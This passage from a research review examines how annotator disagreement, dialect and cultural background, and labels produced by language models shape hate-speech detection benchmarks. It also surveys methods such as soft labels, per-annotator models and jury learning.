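The researchers offer two explanations. The assistants, mostly young, educated and liberal, had learned during training about the consequences of hate speech for marginalised groups, so they may have been especially alert to hostility toward those groups. Or posts on Gab about groups stereotyped as incompetent may be more hateful. If the second explanation is right, the labels in the corpus need not be biased.

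In the third study, they trained three kinds of detector on random parts of the corpus, 100 times each, and counted errors on the remaining posts. All three wrongly flagged posts more often when the posts mentioned groups with low competence or warmth scores. For the detectors built on BERT, a language model from 2018, each extra point of competence was associated with 20 per cent fewer false alarms. These detectors flagged every non-hateful post that mentioned "bisexual", but only about 3 per cent of those that mentioned "Buddhist". The detectors showed no consistent pattern in the hate speech they missed, and one kind had the opposite tendency to the other two.

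The size of the competence effect is hard to judge. If the scale is the same as in the second study, a full point is far larger than any difference between real groups, so the practical effect would be small. Some groups also appear in very few posts.

A bigger difficulty is that the third study measured errors against the corpus's own majority labels, so a detector that copied the annotators' biases perfectly would have made no errors. The false alarms therefore show where detectors departed from the labels. This might have happened even if the annotators labelled every post fairly, because a detector can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate if most posts that mention the group are hateful.

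The three studies show that stereotypes are related to what happens at each stage, but they do not show that bias passes from one stage to the next. A better test is to train the same model on labels from different annotators and compare the results. Chance and colleagues cite such an experiment, in which models trained on the same posts performed differently depending on the first language, age and education of the people who labelled the posts.

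### Dialect bias

If the same people label the training posts and the test posts, the score can hide a bias that the detector learned from them. The best-known example is bias against African American English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews two 2019 papers that documented it. In one, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Detectors trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or came from someone who identified as African American. In the other, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained detectors on five Twitter datasets and found a bias against the dialect in all five.

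Annotators were at least partly responsible for the bias. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to label it offensive. But detectors were still scored against the original labels, so they gained points by repeating the annotators' mistakes. Researchers found the bias only because they compared dialects directly instead of relying on overall scores.

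Later tests have found similar biases in other systems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity model. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Ratios like these can be large even when the difference between the scores is small, if both scores are close to zero.

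Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, made a cleaner comparison by giving 19 language models the same sentences in both dialects. All 19 rated the African American version as angrier, and 18 rated it as more toxic. Since the content was the same, the dialect must have made the difference. Newer and more general models evidently still have the problem, although they may have acquired it from the large body of text they were trained on rather than from hate speech labels.

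Reclaimed slurs cause related errors. Sabadin and colleagues describe results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of test sentences. Four detectors correctly classified only about 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, but almost all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. If so, dataset makers would need to collect different posts as well as improve the labels.

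### Scores against different groups' labels

When a dataset records each group's labels separately, researchers can score a detector against each set. On CREHate, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 80.6 per cent of the American labels, 79.7 per cent of the British, 78.0 per cent of the Australian and South African, and 74.7 per cent of the Singaporean.

Low agreement among the Singaporean annotators may have reduced GPT-4's score against their labels, but South African annotators disagreed almost as much, and GPT-4 still scored 78.0 per cent against theirs. Lee and colleagues also ran a separate comparison using only posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3 per cent of those labels for the United States and 87.1 per cent for Singapore, so low agreement can't easily explain the whole gap.

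It is also unlikely that GPT-4 had just memorised American answers. Most posts in CREHate come from *Social Bias Frames*, whose labels had been public for years, but the model also scored higher against American labels (78.2 per cent) than Singaporean ones (73.5 per cent) on the locally collected posts, which had no such labels. The gap may not be entirely cultural, because the other explanations for Singapore's unusual labels, such as the separate crowdsourcing site, apply here too.

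Telling GPT-4 which country to consider didn't improve its agreement with that country's labels. When the question ended "in Singapore", agreement with Singaporean labels fell from 74.7 to 73.3 per cent. Naming a country changed only 6.5 to 8 per cent of its answers.

Not all models leaned toward American labels. On the local posts, Flan-T5, an older open model, matched 64.6 per cent of Singaporean labels and 58.7 per cent of American ones. But in *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) tested five models on hateful memes, and all five leaned toward American labels. People from different countries labelled the same 300 memes in translation, and the models' answers were closest to the American labels even when the meme and the question were in another country's language.

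*ModelCitizens* allows the same kind of comparison between insiders and outsiders. Suvarna and colleagues scored ten existing systems on 669 of its posts, using the insiders' labels as the correct answers. Of three tools built for moderation, Perspective API scored 58.6 per cent, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6 and Llama Guard 68.7. The general-purpose models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini, all released in 2024 or 2025, scored between 67.9 and 69.7 per cent.

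These are poor results. About 40 per cent of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a system that called everything harmless would score about 60 per cent. But 100 per cent isn't a realistic target, because by the rough calculation given earlier, a second panel of insiders would score only about 80 per cent.

Suvarna and colleagues see the low scores as a sign that the tools are poorly aligned with the targeted communities' views, perhaps because the tools' makers relied on outsiders' labels. That may be right, but they don't report how the tools score against outsiders' labels. If the tools scored equally badly against those, the problem would be that they judge these posts poorly, regardless of who labels them.

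They also ran the sort of training experiment that the stereotype studies lacked. They trained copies of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same posts with different labels, and tested each copy against insiders' labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups together | 74.9% |
| Insiders' | 75.2% |

The choice of training labels does seem to affect the score, but most of the improvement came from training on anyone's labels at all. The scores from insiders' and outsiders' labels differ by about 19 of the 669 test posts, and those from insiders' and combined labels differ by only two. The test also favours the model trained on insiders' labels, since insiders supplied the answers. If outsiders had supplied them, the models might well have ranked differently.

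### Tests of newer models

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a new dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three people born and living in the relevant country labelled each comment as sexist or not. The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Terra with two smaller Arabic models they had trained on these labels. Their main score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on sexist and non-sexist comments and has a maximum of 1.

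GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of the small models had similar scores on the combined test comments, 0.80 and 0.77, but they made opposite mistakes. Between 71 and 86 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, depending on the test set, were comments it called sexist when most annotators did not. The small models missed 12 to 26 per cent of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, compared with 3 to 11 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. A moderation team choosing between the models would want to know about this difference, which the scores don't show.

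The researchers examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist and both small models classified correctly. In 35 of these, someone gave religious advice or told women how to dress. For example, one Egyptian commenter tells a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women and not a choice. All three annotators labelled that comment not sexist.

Whether GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong depends on who should decide. The annotators knew the culture and had read the same definition of sexism that the model received. But each panel had two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so the men could outvote the woman on any comment. A panel of Egyptian feminists might have labelled some comments as the model did.

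The Moroccan comments show how much the choice of annotators can affect a benchmark score. Two of the annotators called 53 to 54 per cent of the test comments sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with them 83 to 85 per cent of the time. The third called only 35 per cent sexist, and the model agreed with that person 73 per cent of the time. The small models agreed about equally with all three. If two of the three annotators had labelled as the third did, GPT-5.6 Terra would probably have lost some or all of its lead on the Moroccan comments, which was its largest in any dialect.

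A model's strictness can also depend on which group a post is about. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applied a Rasch model to language models that had labelled hateful comments. Most of the language models had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful if it targeted Jewish people, and a higher one if it targeted gay people. The balance of target groups in a benchmark can therefore affect a model's score, even if the benchmark's makers chose the annotators well.

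Stronger models can perform less evenly across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a simple word list to two current models built for moderation, in eleven languages. They used pairs of hateful and harmless sentences that look alike, and compared each system with individual native speakers. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

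They also found that reporting only false alarms can make the worst-served language look the most fairly treated. A system that can barely process a language may flag very little, and so rarely flag anything by mistake. People who use that language can then speak freely but get hardly any protection from abuse.

### Discarding the disputed posts

Some dataset makers avoid doubtful labels by keeping only the posts on which all annotators agreed. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) did this for a benchmark that tests whether language models make stereotyped choices when filling in blanks in Reddit posts. Three native speakers judged whether each post contained a stereotype and, if so, whether it was about gender, race or religion and whether it was positive or negative. The benchmark includes only posts for which all three chose the same kind of stereotype.

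| Language | Posts judged | Posts kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6,733 | 3,615 | 54% |
| Spanish | 7,527 | 3,574 | 47% |
| French | 5,348 | 4,521 | 85% |
| German | 6,412 | 5,548 | 87% |
| All | 26,020 | 17,258 | 66% |

Sun then selected 3,000 posts per language for the final benchmark. The filter removed about half of the English and Spanish posts, but only about one in seven of the French and German ones. The removed posts include any that all three annotators thought contained no stereotype, so the table doesn't show exactly how often they disagreed.

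This makes Sun's comparisons between languages harder to interpret. The six models, which date from 2023 and 2024, made the most lopsided choices in German and Spanish and the least lopsided in English. Some of this difference could come from which posts the filter kept. The relationship isn't simple, however, since the filter removed about the same share of posts in Spanish as in English, yet the models' results for those two languages were quite different.

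In the earlier example, filtering out posts on which annotators disagree makes the remaining labels less accurate for posts that need local knowledge. If one in five annotators recognises the reference, three annotators will all miss it in about 51 of the 100 local posts, disagree on 48 and all recognise it in about one. A team that keeps only unanimous posts therefore keeps 51 labelled "harmless" and one labelled "discriminatory", which raises the share of local posts with the wrong label from about 90 per cent to 98. If all the other 900 posts survive, the uninformed detector still scores higher than the informed one, at 90 per cent against 85, though the gap is smaller than before filtering.

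A filter like Sun's, which keeps only posts that every annotator considers stereotyped, would leave just the one correctly labelled post. That avoids wrong labels, but the benchmark then hardly tests local knowledge. Sun reduced this risk for English and Spanish by recruiting annotators who lived in the country a post came from, which should raise the share who recognise a reference.

Filtering also raises scores, because detectors tend to make more mistakes on posts that annotators disagree about. GPT-5.6 Terra and the two small Arabic models were wrong on 30 to 45 per cent of the comments that annotators disagreed about and on 9 to 23 per cent of the others. GPT-4's agreement with American labels on CREHate was about 15 points higher on unanimous posts. Keeping only the posts on which all five countries agreed would have removed 44 per cent of CREHate. Every detector would then have had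 the same score for every country, and the difference between American and Singaporean labels would have disappeared.

Outside the benchmark, detectors also face the difficult posts. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and several older detectors on their representative sample of a day's tweets, and none could find most of the hate speech without also flagging large amounts of other material. This is partly because hate speech is so rare. If a detector catches 90 per cent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, about 95 per cent of its flags will be correct on a benchmark where half the tweets are hateful. If only 0.29 per cent of tweets are hateful, as in this sample, about 5 per cent of its flags will be correct.

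The other reason is borderline content. On average, 38 per cent of the tweets that the best of the older detectors scored as most hateful (the top 0.5 per cent) were offensive but not directed at a protected group. Even trained annotators agreed only moderately on whether a post was hateful or only offensive, so a benchmark without disputed posts would leave out many of the cases that cause the most trouble in practice.

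Teams that filter out disputed questions can at least report what they removed. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a benchmark about how language models assign blame, dropped 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had given different answers. The researchers compared the questions before and after filtering and found that the mix of topics had stayed about the same, but the frequencies of the answers had changed. They acknowledge that this comparison can't recover the discarded judgements.

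## Labels supplied by language models

Many teams now use language models as annotators, mainly because they cost much less than people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers $416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments, about eight cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Models also spare people from reading abuse and make it easier to relabel everything when the guidelines change.

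Evaluation becomes circular when researchers use a language model's labels to score similar models. Suppose a model labels 1,000 posts for a benchmark and gets 60 wrong. A detector built on the same model will probably repeat those mistakes and score close to 100 per cent, while a detector that judges every post correctly will score 94 per cent.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. For *PersonaHate* (2026), eight language models wrote posts about 34 identity groups and six models judged them. A post is labeled as hate if at least four of the six judges classify it that way, as they did for about 110,000 of 791,000 posts. If most of the judges miss an allusion, the vote won't correct them, and a new model with similar training data will look accurate when it makes the same mistake. The posts are also unlikely to contain many allusions that language models don't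 know, since language models wrote them.

Close agreement between models can be misleading. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label Bengali social media comments, and told them to answer "No" when unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. The models labelled 1.85 per cent of comments hateful, compared with 9.2 per cent in a reference based on human judgement. They often agreed, but mostly because they kept answering "No". For sarcasm, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about zero. Models trained on these labels inherited the bias.

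This problem may be due more to the instruction than to the models' grasp of Bengali. Pramanik and colleagues also list human calibration as future work, so it is unclear how reliable their reference is.

Whether a model can replace human annotators depends on what the labels are for. If 60 per cent of people would call a post hateful, a model that labels it "hateful" matches the majority but doesn't show that 40 per cent disagree. A model that predicts the 60–40 split matches both the majority and the spread of labels. But if the annotators all missed a local reference, a model could match both and still be wrong about the post. To label it correctly, the model would need information the annotators didn't have.

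### Matching the majority label

The TikTok project provides some of the best recent evidence that model labels can be good enough for training. Six crowd workers in Germany and two models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if it did both. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on the labels and tested them on about 1,000 comments that at least three people had labelled. The table shows macro-F1 for two of the classifiers.

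| Source of training labels | Number of labels | Cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | Run locally | 0.748 | 0.739 |

With the full set of GPT-5.2 labels, three of the four classifiers did better than with human labels, and german-bert did worse.

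The human labels were at a disadvantage, though, because only one person labelled each training comment, while the test labels came from a majority vote. Agreement between the crowd workers was moderate (alpha was 0.43 to 0.49), so one person's label often differed from what a majority would have chosen. GPT-5.2 evidently provides better training labels than one crowd worker per comment, but the experiment doesn't show that it beats a panel of three, which would have cost about three times as much as one worker.

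The test was also slightly circular, because Hakimi and colleagues used earlier GPT-5.2 labels to choose which comments people would annotate. But the crowd workers agreed with only 49 per cent of GPT-5.2's anti-immigrant labels.

Those earlier labels came from a single combined question, and splitting it in two removed many of GPT-5.2's mistakes. With one question, GPT-5.2 called comments about welfare and economic competition anti-immigrant 28.7 percentage points more often than humans did. With two, the difference was 0.7 points. The change didn't help with comments about border control, which GPT-5.2 still called anti-immigrant 49 points more often than the crowd workers did, and Qwen3.5 55 points more often. Hakimi and colleagues think the models react to border vocabulary in a negative comment, whatever the writer's position. However, the six crowd workers may have been lenient, since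 most were White and the researchers hadn't screened them for political views.

Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made about 2.2 false alarms for every anti-immigrant comment they missed, almost the same ratio as those trained on human labels. With Qwen3.5's labels, the ratio was 3.2. Training on either model's labels also led to a larger share of errors made with over 90 per cent confidence: 11 to 30 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 21 to 39 per cent for Qwen3.5, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would therefore catch a smaller share of the errors made by classifiers trained on model labels.

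Classifiers mislabeled some implicit comments whichever of the three sources supplied their training labels. One comment reads "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by a sarcastic emoji and the word *Leitkultur*, the idea that immigrants should adopt a dominant national culture. The writer could be mocking either that idea or the tolerant sentence before it. The crowd majority chose one reading, and the classifiers confidently predicted the other.

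Results also depend heavily on which model labels the comments. In *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models, all released by early 2025, on 211 difficult comments from pages popular in Singapore. Cohen's kappa between a model and the human labels ranged from 0.17 to 0.42. Gemma 2 found 84 per cent of the hateful comments, but only 43 per cent of its flags were correct. Mistral Small found 25 per cent, and 70 per cent of its flags were correct. These figures imply that Gemma 2 flagged more than five times as many comments as Mistral Small. Ferrara concludes that model labels can't establish how much hate there is, and mainly compares English, Chinese and Malay comments.

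The best of the eight, Phi-4, did far better on another sample of 89 comments, with a kappa of 0.91, and missed no hateful comments. But about half of that sample was hateful, as calculated from the published scores. In the full collection, Ferrara's procedure confirmed only 3,323 hateful comments among 1.76 million that mentioned one of eleven groups. A sample of 89 can't show how many other hateful comments Phi-4 missed in the full collection.

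### Names and dialect

A model can match most gold labels and still label some writers unfairly. Törnberg tested 19 models in early 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Besides the dialect comparison described earlier, Törnberg gave the models 211 short self-introductions, varying only the first name among 200 names associated with Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about each person, such as whether the person was lazy or intelligent.

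| Judgement | Change to the text | Average change in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Black name instead of White | +1.2 points |
| Self-disciplined | Black name instead of White | −6.0 points |
| Hireable | Arab name instead of White | +7.6 points |
| Toxic | African American English | +9.1 points |
| Angry | African American English | +15.3 points |
| Hireable | African American English | −30.5 points |
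| Educated speaker | African American English | −68.8 points |
| Professional tone | African American English | −77.4 points |

Names had small effects, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant. Black names made 18 of the 19 models more likely to answer that someone was aggressive, but the difference was significant for just one model. Dialect had much larger effects. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to penalise minority names in hiring, which auditors can easily check, but have paid less attention to dialect.

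The toxicity and anger results are more relevant to hate speech than the largest effects, such as the one on professional tone, but they come from only 20 pairs of confrontational messages. Many people associate a professional tone with standard English, fairly or not, and Törnberg didn't collect human ratings for comparison. Törnberg also produced the African American English versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not sound like real posts.

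Törnberg warns that checking a model against a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal such biases. The set may contain few posts in the dialect, and the human annotators may have had the same bias.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Because a model may have its own biases, a team might seek a wider range of views through persona prompting, telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, tested this on about 136,000 labels that more than 8,000 people had given to comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For each label, they gave a small open model called Solar the annotator's age, gender, race, politics and other traits, and had it label the same comment.

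They then compared annotators who had a given characteristic with those who didn't, separately for each group that comments targeted. They measured the direction of any difference with

I = (H − M) / (H + M)

where H counts the cases in which annotators with the characteristic gave the harsher label and M those in which they gave the milder one. A value of 1 means that they were harsher whenever the labels differed.

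Human annotators differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of characteristic and target, while the personas did so in only 65. In the 36 combinations where both differed, the personas' biases bore almost no relation to those of the people they imitated (the correlation between the human and simulated values of I was −0.105). Three other small models gave similar results.

The figure of 900 may be too high, because the significance test treats every label as independent even though each person supplied about 17. One very strict person could make a small group look different, whereas the model's labels don't reflect individual habits. Such differences between people would also weaken the correlation. The results are therefore better evidence that personas had little effect than that they changed labels in the wrong direction.

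Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested 21 personas with GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B on 500 posts. With GPT-OSS-120B, labels from personas of different religions, races or political views agreed far more closely than real annotators' labels usually do (alpha 0.81 to 0.86). Labels from Qwen3-32B's personas agreed less (0.52 to 0.66), though some of the disagreement may be random variation between runs.

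All three models tended to give posts more severe ratings than the gold labels. Mistral-Medium and GPT-OSS-120B matched the gold labels better with a right-wing persona than with a left-wing one, but the right-wing persona also led them to flag fewer posts. The persona may have made the models more lenient without reproducing how conservatives read the posts. The hate speech data didn't record annotators' backgrounds, so Yang and colleagues could compare personas with real groups only on sentiment and common-sense questions. On those, personas made little difference and sometimes made the models match the groups less closely.

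Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found much the same when models from 2024 labelled sexist tweets. Personas changed GPT-4o's accuracy by at most two percentage points and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in Spanish from 64 to 58 per cent.

Models do better when researchers ask them about a group instead of telling them to impersonate one of its members. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. For each of 120 comments, they compared the estimates with the judgements of at least 50 American crowd workers from that group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group, and about as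 accurate as the average of three to five members' own judgements of whether the comment was toxic.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the average of so few people's answers is a very rough estimate. Suppose 60 per cent of women would call a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and averaging *k* answers reduces this to 0.24/*k*. With four women, the typical error is still √0.06, or about 24 percentage points, so a model that is usually off by that much would do just as well.

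A larger human panel soon overtakes the model, and asking the model again hardly helps. When *k* estimates come from similar sources, the expected squared error of their average is

error = b² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V/*k*

where b is the bias they share, V is the variance of a single estimate around that bias, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. More estimates shrink only the last term. A model's repeated answers vary little to begin with, so most of its error is shared bias.

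Amin and colleagues also tested sensitivity to a particular group separately from general skill at the task, and people still did better than models on that sensitivity. This may explain why the same kind of model can estimate a group's average well but imitate its members badly. It may estimate well how toxic Americans in general find a comment, but less well how women and men differ in their judgments.

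### Predicting disagreement

For a yes-or-no label, the share of people who would answer yes also determines how divided they are. But a model can estimate this share fairly well on average without recognising which posts divide people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the variance of annotators' labels. If a share *p* of annotators applies the label, this variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they are evenly split. On 1,000 random posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, the best language model setup had a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual variance. A much smaller model trained on the human labels reached 0.55.

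Ni and colleagues also selected 200 posts on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. The best setup's estimate of *p* was off by 17 percentage points on average. A constant estimate of 50 per cent would have done at least as well, because *p* was always between about 33 and 67 per cent. The language models' estimates evidently understated the disagreement on many of these posts. The small trained model did even worse, with an average error of 26 points.

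Asking a language model for a percentage worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) also found that prompts with examples often failed to capture the range of human judgements.

Models trained to reason towards a single checkable answer, as in mathematics, did worse on divisive posts than ordinary versions of the same models. In a sample of cases where the two versions' predictions differed, the reasoning model usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Amin and colleagues also found that reasoning could worsen estimates of group opinion. Larger models predicted the majority label better, but size helped less with predicting disagreement.

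The models Ni and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. The TikTok project doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 does. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels kept their lead when the test accounted for human disagreement, but the model itself gave only yes-or-no answers and did not estimate how divided people would be.

### Whether models know what a panel doesn't

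A current model's training data probably includes material on Section 377A and the Chávez funeral, so the model may be able to interpret references that many foreign annotators would miss. There is little evidence that models use this information when they label posts.

On Ferrara's sample of 89 comments, Phi-4's kappa was 1.00 for English, 0.89 for Chinese and 0.65 for Malay, while Qwen2.5's was 0.68, 0.40 and 0.56. These results have limited relevance because the samples for each language are tiny and the models received the Chinese and Malay comments in machine translation, which may have removed allusions. When Ferrara checked the labels against the original-language comments, kappa was only 0.56.

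Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label 5,000 comments in the original Bangla. The models were already old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and many did poorly. GPT-4o mini, for example, had an F1 score of 42 per cent when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician. The labels could also change with the identity in the prompt. Switching from "journalist" to "not journalist" produced a mismatch of 31 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the mismatch was less than 1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 between "female" and "not female".

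Missing local knowledge is only one possible reason for the low scores. Hasan and colleagues deliberately chose overlapping categories, including "offensive", "harmful" and "harassment", and scores rose when they removed some of these categories. Their main example demands that someone "be beaten with shoes" and thrown out of the BCB, Bangladesh's cricket board. A model can classify this as a call for violence without information about the person.

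The closest evidence on newer models comes from Bazaid and Zubiaga's test of GPT-5.6 Terra. The model flagged religious advice as sexist when local annotators did not, which looks more like a difference in norms than a gap in knowledge.

A proper test would use posts whose allusions local experts had explained in advance. Researchers could then compare how often a model and annotators who lack the background identify each allusion. They couldn't use those annotators' majority label as the correct answer, because that would penalise a better-informed model.

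Until someone runs such a test, a team can ask a model to explain each reference and have a local reader check the explanation. An automatic check is not enough, because most of the models that Hasan and colleagues tested produced explanations that closely resembled human ones on similarity measures, even when the models had chosen the wrong label.

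## Training and scoring with disagreement kept

Perspectivism is the view that differing labels on subjective tasks can be legitimate readings, so datasets should keep them all instead of only the majority label. Researchers have developed several ways to train detectors on all the labels and to score those detectors without a single gold label for each text.

### What a dataset has to include

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of detail at which teams publish labels. The level determines which methods other researchers can use.

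| What the team publishes | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| One gold label per post | Train and score against that label |
| The share of annotators who chose each label | Train on soft labels and compare distributions |
| Each annotator's labels, under an anonymous ID | Model and score annotators separately |
| The same, with annotators' backgrounds | Choose a jury, or predict and score a group's judgements |

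They recommend the third level for subjective tasks, and the fourth where a team can share the information responsibly. In their analysis, the majority label represented some annotators much better than others. In a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts, 27 of the 82 annotators had a chance-corrected agreement below 0.3 with the majority label for "disgust". Some of the 27 may just have been careless. In a sentiment dataset, average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a small gap compared with the variation within each group.

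### Training on soft labels

A soft label records the proportion of annotators who chose each category. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and the third calls it offensive, the soft label is 0.67 hateful and 0.33 offensive. During training, the model assigns its own probabilities to the categories, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log q<sub>k</sub>

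Here p<sub>k</sub> is the share of annotators who chose category *k* and q<sub>k</sub> is the model's probability for it. With a hard label of "hateful", a model that gives that category a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 0.67 has a loss of 0.41. With the soft label, the losses are 1.54 and 0.64, so the less certain model has the lower loss. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels on the grounds that training on single labels makes models falsely confident about ambiguous cases.

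*Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) describes a simpler procedure that has the same training objective on average. In each pass through the data, the program picks one annotator's label at random for each example and treats it as correct.

Soft labels require only the share of annotators who chose each label, and a model trained on them makes predictions for the annotator pool as a whole. If it predicts that 33 per cent of annotators would object to a post, the prediction doesn't show whether they belong to the group the post is about.

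### Modelling each annotator

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on modelling disagreement. The oldest methods assume that each post has one true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong. Newer methods predict the label each annotator would give. Some add a separate output layer for each annotator to a shared language model. Others represent each annotator as a list of numbers that the model learns from that person's labels. This works better when there are thousands of annotators and each labelled only a few posts.

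*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) tested separate heads on the Gab Hate Corpus. A standard model trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 57.3. A model with 18 heads, one per annotator, scored 59.5 when the heads decided by majority vote. Training took 22.3 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the standard model. Disagreement between the heads also tracked disagreement between the real annotators better than the standard model's confidence did.

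This method needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators supplied an average of about 4,800 labels each. Another dataset, labelled for emotion, had 82 annotators, some of whom had labelled fewer than 100 posts. Separate heads outperformed the standard model on only two of its six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, separate heads did better on four.

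Each head represents a particular annotator, so a team still has to decide how to combine their predictions. If the team takes a majority vote, the output again represents the majority of the pool.

### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator of a detector choose whose judgements determine the score. A model learns to predict each annotator's rating from the comment, the annotator's background and an individual ID. The operator then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws many juries of matching annotators from the dataset, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The final score is the median of those averages. The operator can also change the jury's makeup by topic, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

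The researchers used 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from a pool of 17,280 annotators. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 on average. Adding annotators' backgrounds reduced this error to 0.81, and adding their IDs reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement came from the IDs, as in the experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues. The standard model was least accurate for Black annotators, with an error of 1.12, which the full model reduced to 0.65.

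Eighteen moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch then designed juries, and the researchers could analyse sixteen of these. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries representative of the original annotator pool would have had, and they changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The model predicted these jurors' ratings with less error than a standard model (0.62 against 1.05), so the changed classifications were probably closer to what the chosen jurors thought. The moderators still had to decide who the right jurors were.

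### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses two models. The first, trained on *Social Bias Frames*, identifies the group a post might harm. The second predicts how annotators from that group would rate the post, even if they are a small minority of the annotators.

Using the same ratings as the jury study, they found that a text-only model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.88 points. Adding annotators' backgrounds and their answers to a survey about their online experiences reduced the error to 0.69. The survey alone helped as much as the backgrounds alone, which could let teams collect less sensitive information. Predictions of the targeted group's average rating also improved, by 22 per cent.

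Part of this gain may come from the model recognising individual annotators, because more than 91 per cent of the combinations of answers belonged to only one person. But adding ID numbers made the predictions worse, perhaps because a language model can't make much use of an arbitrary number. Publishing these combinations would also put annotators' privacy at risk.

For implicit discrimination, the weak point is the first step, identifying the target group. If the model doesn't identify the rats in the Knin cartoon as standing for Serbs, it won't use Serbs' predicted ratings.

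### The HateXplain study

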